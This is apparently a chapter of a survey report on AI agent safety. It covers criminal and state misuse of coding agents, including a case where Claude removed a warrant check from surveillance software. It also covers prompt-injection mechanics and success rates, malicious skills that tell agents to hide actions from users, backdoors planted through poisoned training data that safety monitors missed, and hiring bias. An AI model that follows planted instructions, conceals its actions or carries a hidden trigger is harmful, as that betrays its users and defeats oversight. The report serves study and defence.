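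None of these results shows that reinforcement learning weakened refusal in the commercial models. Outsiders rarely get to test such a model before and after its training in tool use, and developers can include safety rewards in that training or filter requests and replies afterwards. Yang and colleagues trained only for correct answers, so their result is best read as a warning about that practice, which is common in published work on search agents and probably uncommon in the products of large companies.

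Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether training a model to run code weakens refusal as search training does. There is some reason to expect that it does, because rewards based on code tests, like search rewards, don't depend on the purpose of a task. The gap between conversation and action also isn't limited to search, since Rodríguez and colleagues' requests called for many kinds of tool. But a coding model might learn different habits from its training. Settling the question would require testing the same model on the same harmful requests before and after that training, as Yang and colleagues did for search. The answer matters more for code because a harmful program can carry out a crime, while a harmful query only retrieves information, and criminals already use coding agents.

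## Deliberate misuse by an agent's user

A criminal who gets instructions from a chatbot still has to carry out the steps and work out what went wrong when one fails, but an agent can do both. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and each attempt at a step independently has an 80% chance of working. Someone who tries each step once completes the fraud about 11% of the time. An agent that reads the error after each failure and tries each step up to three times completes it about 92% of the time.

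A user who misuses an agent doesn't have to understand the errors it runs into, and can run many copies against different victims at once. Honest users also want agents to be persistent and fast, so developers train them to be, and that training can also make agents less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and demand ransoms. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways into networks, collected passwords and chose which data to take. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions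 but left many decisions to it. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a filter for this kind of activity.

A month later Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start a break-in and which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and its operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

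Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It also notified the authorities and affected organisations.

### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In four of them, agents and people divided the work roughly as follows:

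| Who acted | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Carried out much of the work against more than 20 organisations, and rebuilt the group's malicious software when security products detected it | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Did nearly all the work in a theft that reached about 200 customers of one software company | Set general goals and demanded ransoms |
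| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Built the system and took part in break-ins |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Helped to get inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, mostly political | Set the agents' tasks |

Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these operations, usually after the damage had begun. Bans also don't always last. In a separate case, a platform that gave covert access to Claude to virologists, some of them at military institutions, was back within days of being banned.

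Accounts from outside Anthropic describe attacks on a similar scale. A financially motivated attacker used a team of agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that a gang stole passwords and other details from more than 400 Latin American institutions, including banks.

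*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 25 September, in which one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks. They breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and had no further work to do after starting the agents.

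Official bodies have published less detail. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, that AI-assisted attacks had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) lists a theft of government data in which a hacker used Claude. The OECD entry is weaker evidence because the Mexican authorities deny the breach and an AI system wrote the entry's reasoning.

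### Fraud, exposure and surveillance

Some fraud depends more on conversation than on hacking. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. It advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio hired real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

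Refusal offered almost no protection, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and did not reveal the scheme. In a few cases, such as when a user mentioned a serious illness, Claude recognised possible harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

An agent can also help someone fake a skill for months. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. The operatives seemed unable to do basic technical work without Claude. The jobs were meant to raise money for North Korea's weapons programmes.

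Evidence on harassment is thinner, but the French-speaking activist, working alone with Claude's help, built a tool well suited to it. The tool was a set of anonymous websites where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The underlying database had tens of millions of rows and included national health identifiers.

Governments have also used agents to replace programmers and analysts. A single consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the feature that compiles a dossier on any phone number. In China, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Claude at first refused a police academy student's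 request, but the student then got it to name ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning.

Claude's refusals were inconsistent in these cases. It refused two Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of their requests to write surveillance software. In the experiments on tool phrasing, models were similarly more likely to refuse harmful wording than harmful steps.

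### How misuse is measured

Case reports show that misuse happens, but they can't show how likely a given agent is to assist with it, which benchmarks try to measure. An early benchmark, AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2025), gives agents openly malicious requests and simulated tools, and scores how much of each harmful task they complete.

That score combines willingness and skill. If each task either succeeds or fails, then

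$$\text{harmful completion}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{success rate when not refusing}$$

Suppose that a tester gives two agents 100 harmful tasks each, with these results:

| Agent | Refuses | Succeeds when it doesn't refuse | Completes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 6% |

Agent A looks safer because it refuses more often, while agent B looks safer because it completes fewer harmful tasks. B attempts most of the harmful tasks but usually fails. If its developer makes the next version as competent as A without changing how often it refuses, harmful completion will rise from 6% to 54%. The refusal rate indicates that risk, while the completion rate measures how much harm the agent can do now. A tester should also report how well the agent does on harmless tasks, to show whether a low harmful completion rate comes from good judgment or general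 incompetence.

Real results include cases like this. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, tried several kinds of safety training on open models. These are their scores for Qwen3-14B, where a lower AgentHarm score and a higher tool-use score are better:

| Version | AgentHarm score | Ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 85.3 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse responses | 0.0 | 0.2 |
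| After RUBAS training | 0.0 | 82.5 |

The two trained versions look equally safe on AgentHarm, but one had broken down and could barely use tools. The working version's score of zero covers only openly malicious requests. That version still failed 21% of cases on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader test with ten kinds of safety failure.

Serious misuse can also occur even when a model refuses most malicious requests. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the user still developed software with it for spying on individuals. One reason is that a refusal usually has no consequences for the user, so a criminal can ask for something else. A benchmark that gives each request only once therefore understates what a persistent user can obtain.

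Developers also measure what an agent can do when it doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did when it switched off its filters for ExploitGym. These tests estimate the harm an agent could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic has built new such tests for locating people from small pieces of information and for engineering weapons, and finds that models are improving steadily on both.

Real-world misuse is harder to measure. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 289 attacks reported between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. AI ran 25 on its own and 67 partly on its own, and assisted a person in the other 197. Attacks run at least partly by AI on its own rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from greater attention to AI. Claude's prominence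 in the documented cases may also be partly due to how much Anthropic publishes.

### How much agents add

Skilled people could have carried out most of these attacks without AI. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and the Chinese state-sponsored group of 2025 relied mainly on freely available security tools. Agents might add little to the threat if determined criminals already had what they needed.

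A case investigated by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives this view some support. A Chinese-speaking hacker used an agent running on DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable systems. All of the agent's recorded attempts failed, while the hacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent also accidentally exposed the hacker's files to the internet, which let the investigators see the operation.

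The comparison is imperfect because the agent and the hacker attacked different software. Unit 42 concludes that the agent failed narrowly, because the targets' settings happened to block it. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the failed attempts are in the agent's own logs.

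The argument that agents add a great deal is that they lower the cost of attacks and the skill required, rather than that they provide new techniques. The hacker in the autumn campaign spent about $4 per website and succeeded against about one in 12, so each breach cost about $50 in AI use. Suppose hiring people to do the same work would cost $400 per website, with the same success rate. Each breach would then cost about $4,800, and a thief would ignore any company whose data was worth less. With agents, a company whose data is worth $100 becomes a profitable target.

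Attackers also need less skill when they use agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who used more than 1,000 agent sessions to do what would once have taken more expertise. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone criminals and state agencies now work in similar ways.

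The evidence that agents make attacks cheaper and let more people carry them out is fairly strong. There is less evidence that they make the most serious attacks more harmful. In Anthropic's 2026 report, a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. A case report can't show what the attacker would have managed without an agent. A better test would compare how similar people do on the same tasks with and without one.

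### The same abilities in defence

Agents that can search code for flaws and sort through large amounts of data are dual use, because these abilities help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the 2025 espionage campaign, and gives defence as its main reason for continuing to develop models with these abilities.

Refusals can hinder defense against attacks. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first sought help from a closed model, available only through its developer's service. Forlini reports that the model refused because of its safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to fend off the attack.

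The researchers who studied the 14-company attack also oppose broader refusals, which they think would hurt defenders more than attackers. The attacker's sessions produced only ten policy violation notices, and thousands of security professionals describe their work to agents every day in much the same terms as the attacker did. This is a good argument against refusing whole subjects, but a weaker one when an agent is about to act on someone else's system, because a developer could require proof of permission first.

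It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can examine their own systems before anyone attacks, with full access to the code. But they have to install each repair everywhere, while an attacker needs only one system that still has the flaw. The Russian group's agents also changed the group's software as soon as security products recognised it, which made each detection less useful to defenders.

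### Open-weight models

Anthropic could stop these operations from using Claude because it runs the model, sees how people use it and can close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer. Users can also retrain such a model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Some open models would need little retraining to comply with harmful requests. As released, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 and 57.8 on AgentHarm in tests by Loye and colleagues, and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 23.6. These models are small, so they are less useful for a difficult attack than their scores might suggest.

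Banning an account does little to stop a system that already runs on local models. The consultant designed the Malian surveillance system with Claude, but it runs on models installed on its owner's premises. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's development work with Claude but not the surveillance.

Public evidence of criminals removing safeguards from open-weight models is limited relative to the concern about it. The hacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek through the developer's own online service, where the company could have monitored or blocked the requests. OpenAI refused requests that broke its policies and disabled an account it believes was linked to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. In the autumn campaign, however, the hacker used Claude alongside DeepSeek, so a closed model's safeguards did not prevent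 the breaches.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that capable open models could lead to widespread and potentially devastating cyberattacks, and has suggested that governments may need to restrict these models. Others argue that open models help defenders more than attackers, and the Hugging Face case supports that view. Anthropic competes with the makers of open models, but Amodei's concern has a basis apart from that interest, because a developer who discovers a danger after releasing the weights cannot recall the copies.

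Keeping a model closed may not stop others from copying its abilities either. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model, and if its maker publishes the weights, nobody can add safeguards to the versions people have already downloaded.

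## Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Prompt injection lets an outsider direct an agent through the text it reads, so the agent can end up working for a criminal even when its user is honest. Banning malicious users doesn't prevent this, and refusal helps less than it does against misuse, because the user's request is harmless and each planted step can look like part of the job. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even trusted users can set off such an attack without knowing it.

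### One injection, step by step

Suppose a teacher asks her agent to look up the opening hours of five museums and email them to her colleagues. The operator of one museum's website has added a line of white text on a white background, asking AI assistants to call the museum's café the best in the city.

The agent fetches the five pages, and the harness adds their text to the prompt, including the line that the teacher can't see. The model writes its output based on one continuous sequence containing the harness's instructions, the teacher's request and the websites' text. If it treats the hidden line as an instruction, it praises the café in the email and calls the email tool, which sends the message from the teacher's account under her name. The mail server wouldn't normally block the message, because she gave the agent permission to send email.

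Harnesses usually label text that comes from tools, and developers train models to give it less authority than the user's request. But the label is also text, and a model's learned tendency to respect it can fail. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because a programmer who asks it to install software wants it to follow the installation guide. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and skilled attackers write instructions that seem to serve it.

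Tool descriptions are an especially good place to hide hostile instructions, because the harness often puts the descriptions in the prompt even if the agent never uses the tool.

### How often injections succeed

Developers and security firms measure this risk by letting attackers try repeatedly and counting how often at least one attempt works. The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's models. These come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from two reports by the technology news site VentureBeat, one on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on Claude Opus 4.8:

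| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Same benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.0%, or 2.1% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
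| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |

Attack success rates depend heavily on the type of test. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment in February 2026, but attacks in a graphical interface usually succeeded if the attacker kept trying. The later Opus 4.8 has a higher attack success rate in coding, probably because the test was different, not because the model is weaker.

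Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly on the Gray Swan benchmark, and Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high overall risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

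$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Extra attempts help attackers less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. For example, if no attack can work in a third of situations, the overall success rate cannot exceed 67%, however many attempts are made.

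Whether attempts succeed independently matters less when an attacker targets many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page whose planted text works on 1% of them, the attacker can expect to hijack about 100 either way. The attacker writes the text only once and loses nothing when an attempt fails.

### What running code adds

In the museum example, the only harm is one silly email. If the hijacked agent can run code, the planted text can also make it search for access keys, such as the one PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file. The attacker can then use any keys it finds from another computer, long after the user has closed the session.

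The agent can also install software, which usually means running code written by a stranger. That code can be malicious, like the package Mythos 5 published during a test.

Some changes an agent makes remain after the session ends. It can alter a program that runs whenever the computer starts, add a flaw to the project it is working on, or write false information into the notes it will read next time. To recover, the user has to find every change and replace every key the agent could have read, but may not know that anything happened.

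### Malicious skills in public registries

Users also install hostile instructions themselves, inside skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with small programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The programs run on the user's computer with the user's full privileges. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and within about three months two community registries listed more than 98,000 of them, usually without a security review.

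Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected all 98,380 skills from the two registries in January 2026. An automated scan for suspicious code and wording flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and recorded which files it touched and which computers it contacted. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious.

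One malicious skill was a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. Another was an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. A single publisher produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, about 85, from templates that imitated known brands.

The confirmed skills make up about one in 630 of the total, but the true share is probably higher. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, the test missed about 80 attacks among all the candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained parts that never ran during the one-minute test, so their purpose is unclear.

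Ordinary malware scanners are poorly suited to this problem. Of the 632 harmful features the researchers labelled in the 157 skills, 84.2% were in the written instructions rather than the programs. Some of these instructions told the agent to hide its actions from the user.

### Agents that copy poisoned skills

The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Removal stops new downloads, but it may not be enough for agents that write their own skills, store them and base new skills on stored ones. Such agents can create flawed tools by accident, and an attacker can exploit the same process.

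In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted malicious skills in the libraries of coding agents built on six models, then gave the agents 153 real programming tasks. The attack worked when an agent looking for an example read a planted skill and copied its harmful code into a new skill of its own, even if the agent never ran the planted one. This happened in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model, and the libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted.

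The researchers had wrapped the harmful code in text that encouraged copying. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 41.8% of tasks with that text and 11.1% without it, so the text accounts for most of the effect and ordinary imitation for the rest.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the planted skills and let the agents continue. Agents built on three of the six models stayed infected because their libraries still held the copies they had made. In the fifth round, the agent built on Qwen3 added a new malicious skill in 68% of tasks. A blocklist of the attacker's skills would miss these copies because the agent had renamed them.

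These rates apply only to libraries that someone has already poisoned, so they don't show how often agents become infected in practice. Agents choose skills by how well the skills' descriptions match the task, so an attacker can raise the rate by tailoring the descriptions. Descriptions written for one family of tasks raised it to as much as 86.7%. A standing instruction against this kind of copying cut the rate to 6.7% or less without significantly reducing task completion, although the researchers call it a soft control whose effect depends on the model.

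### How much the attacker can reach

A planted web page gives an attacker only indirect access to the agent, while a malicious skill may let the attacker change the agent's memory or instructions. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared different levels of access in *Risky-Bench*, giving seven agents 750 simulated tasks in food delivery, in-person shopping and dining, and travel booking. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break a specific safety rule, for example by ordering food the user was allergic to.

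| Attacker's access | What the attacker could change | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The user's requests | 20.3% on average in food delivery |
| Interface | Product descriptions and other surroundings | 11.1% on average in food delivery |
| Internal state | The agent's memory of earlier sessions | Over 50% for every agent except Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Internal state | Results returned by internal tools | Over 80% for Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 in all three areas |
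| Control | The agent's standing instructions | 84% for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 |

Averaged over all tasks, between 25% and 60% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. These averages combine very different situations. Attacks through product descriptions, which are closest to ordinary prompt injection, succeeded least often. An attacker who can rewrite the standing instructions has already broken into the system, and an agent is supposed to obey those instructions. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available.

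The agents were much more likely to follow hostile instructions that seemed to come from their own system than those from outside. Adding the relevant safety rules to the prompt cut the success rate of attacks through product descriptions from 11.1% to 4.4%, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 45.3% of the time with those rules in place.

Reasoning before acting didn't reliably help either. Zheng and colleagues tested four models with and without it, and reasoning made attacks through the standing instructions more successful in every case, by up to 42 percentage points. The models tended to use their reasoning to justify the hostile instruction. Reasoning did help Claude Haiku 4.5 against false memories, lowering the attack success rate by eight percentage points in all three areas.

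### Poisoning the training itself

An attacker who can influence training may not need to plant instructions later. They can try to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of poisoned records can plant a backdoor in a tool-using agent. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 4,000 records of another agent doing customer service tasks. When 100 of the records (2.5%) were poisoned, the trained agent sent private user data to an attacker in 97% of tests that contained the trigger. With 80 poisoned records it did so in 1% of tests, and with 40 it never did.

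The model learned by imitating such records before any reinforcement learning, though people sometimes call them poisoned rollouts. The researchers then added reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. This raised the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 35.4% to about 45%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the outcome reward never penalised the hidden behaviour.

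An attacker can corrupt the training records without having access to them, because developers often collect them by running a strong agent on websites and tools, where it may follow a prompt injection. In a second experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output, and the resulting mistakes made up 5% of the training records. Agents trained on these records followed the same planted instructions 100% of the time, compared with 17% without that training. A successful injection during data collection can therefore make agents later trained on that data easier to hijack.

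In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) poisoned the rollouts themselves. Several parties trained small models together and shared their rollouts, a quarter of which came from an attacker. The attacker's answers were correct, so they earned full reward, but they also contained extra text. Because GRPO credits all the text in a successful rollout, the honest parties' models learned the extra text too. Within 40 rounds, nearly all their answers to mathematics problems contained a planted phrase. In programming, more than half of their solutions used a software library that an attacker could control. Screening the shared rollouts stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long.

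An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned problems, about 2% of the total, to reinforcement learning data. After training on mathematics, Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies in 75.7% of tests with the trigger, compared with 10.7% for a copy trained on clean data.

Attackers can also act much earlier, by poisoning the web text that models first learn from. OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* describes an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when given a trigger. Making an agent run a malicious command after all its later training seems to require more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the text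 planted a backdoor that survived every later stage of training, including reinforcement learning for tool use. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the backdoor worked only 1.4% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the earlier training of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would very occasionally forward a user's question to an outside server. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned more reward than an unaided attempt. During reinforcement learning on clean data, Qwen forwarded none of the training questions for 144 steps, but close to 100% of them by step 300. The share reached about 20% on unfamiliar questions.

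Whoever runs such a server sees every question the model forwards and can shape the model's later behaviour. When the server's answers included insecure code, Qwen's own rate of insecure code on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more resistant to this influence and refused to copy a product advertisement from the server, but it still forwarded questions. The attack requires internet access during training, and reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor when the researchers poisoned only 2% of the earlier data.

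General-purpose tools were poor at detecting the behaviour. A standard safety filter flagged 13 of 409 sampled rollouts, none of them for contacting the server. A language model that reviewed a sample of rollouts raised 22 alarms, of which one was correct. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the behaviour, since every forwarded question left a visible request to the same unfamiliar address.

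## How agents treat people unfairly

Agents can also harm people through social bias, which means systematically treating people differently by group without justification. Some users explicitly ask for discrimination, though bias is harder to notice when nobody has asked for it. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* found that models often complied with requests to discriminate when the requests described tool operations.

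### A screening script that uses postcodes

Suppose a retailer has 200 applicants for shop jobs and asks an agent to shortlist those likely to stay for at least a year. The agent reads the records of past employees, finds that people from certain postcodes stayed longer, and writes a script that gives applicants from those postcodes extra points. The script doesn't use race or religion directly, but both are often correlated with where people live. The script shortlists 30 of the 100 applicants from group A and 18 of the 100 from group B.

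The difference in pass rates is 12 percentage points, and the ratio is

$$\frac{18/100}{30/100}=0.6$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers, a group's pass rate counts as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B would have needed 24 passes to reach that threshold.

A ratio of 0.6 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that the rule doesn't account for sampling error, so ratios from small samples often fall below the threshold by chance. Even if the script passed both groups at the same rate in the long run, a gap of at least 12 points would appear in about 5% of samples this size.

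The ratio doesn't show the cause either. More applicants in group A may have had retail experience, in which case some of the gap would remain without the postcode rule. Rerunning the script on the same people with their postcodes changed would show how much the rule contributes. Someone would still have to judge whether the rule is justified, since a short commute may help people stay in the job.

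A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove fairness. Pass rates of 90% and 78% give a ratio of 0.87 but still differ by 12 points.

A script also applies one biased choice to many more people than a single human decision would affect. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the same rates would pass 1,500 people from group A and 900 from group B. The retailer sees only a shortlist, and each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The script runs without errors and may predict past employees' records well, so an outcome reward based on those records would reinforce it.

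### Where bias enters

Models first learn from text that reflects existing inequalities and stereotypes. Later training can add bias through its rewards. These often come from reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score responses.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one such judge by showing it identical responses to prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. The judge systematically gave higher rewards when the prompt was the white or male version. Under GRPO, this fixed bonus would cancel out, because the algorithm compares only attempts at the same prompt. But the judge also preferred responses tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, and GRPO does pass that preference on to the model, which can therefore learn to answer the two groups differently.

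Reward models also reflect some people's views better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found little text resembling African American Language in the public preference data used to train the reward models it examined. Automated code tests don't rely on reward models, but they can still be biased if their "correct" answers come from biased past decisions.

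An agent can also pick up bias while it works. If it searches the web for applicants, it may find an old news report of an arrest but no report of the acquittal, and such coverage may affect some groups more than others. Few experiments have tested this. Morla and colleagues planned a test with retrieved documents but left it out of the first version of their benchmark.

Tools may work better for some people than for others. *DUCX* (2026), a study of agents that interpret chest X-rays, separates three sources of unfairness: the tools an agent is exposed to, its moves from one tool to the next, and the model's reasoning. An audit of the model alone would miss the first two.

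### Tests with matched applicants

Researchers can test whether a model treats people unfairly by giving it two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often its answer changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs per model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They used real US job advertisements and distinctively Black or white names, and asked the models whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

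GPT-3.5, from 2023, treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment with 108 large US employers.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names over white-sounding ones, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

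Gao and colleagues suggest that training meant to reduce bias first overcorrected and then became more accurate. This explanation fits the pattern, but they tested only finished models, and only one was from 2023. The models also gave one-word answers, without tools and with any reasoning mode switched off. An agent that researches each applicant before answering might behave differently.

Morla and colleagues had four models make 7,909 hiring, lending and medical triage decisions about invented people whose names suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. They tested 34 combinations of model, decision type and prompt, and found a consistent difference between groups in only four, all in hiring. In all four, candidates with white men's names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale.

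In one hiring condition, the model advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of the two rates is 0.774, just below the four-fifths threshold. This is weak evidence of a general problem, because it is one result out of 34 and is based on only 24 invented profiles.

The study also exposed an error that can make a fair model look biased. Models often score the same application differently on repeated runs, so researchers compare the gap between groups with this random variation. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is naturally larger than the gap between two scores, by a factor of about 2.25 on average even if group has no effect. An early draft of the study reported a ratio of 2.4 as substantial bias, when almost all of it came from comparing six scores with two.

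Courts and regulators have begun to examine automated hiring. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the tools discriminated. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

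### Stated views and actions

A model that gives neutral answers about social groups may still act on stereotypes. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested this in 12 cases that combined four situations with gender, race or political ideology. They told GPT-4o what someone had decided, such as to evacuate before a possible flood, and asked which group the person most likely belonged to, allowing "unknown" as an answer. They then had GPT-4o invent 100 people from each group and role-play each one making the decision.

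| Measure | When asked about groups | When acting as group members |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a significant gap | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest group | 0.083 | 0.549 |

In one case, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed advice to stay away from a protest, while none of the Black or Native American characters did.

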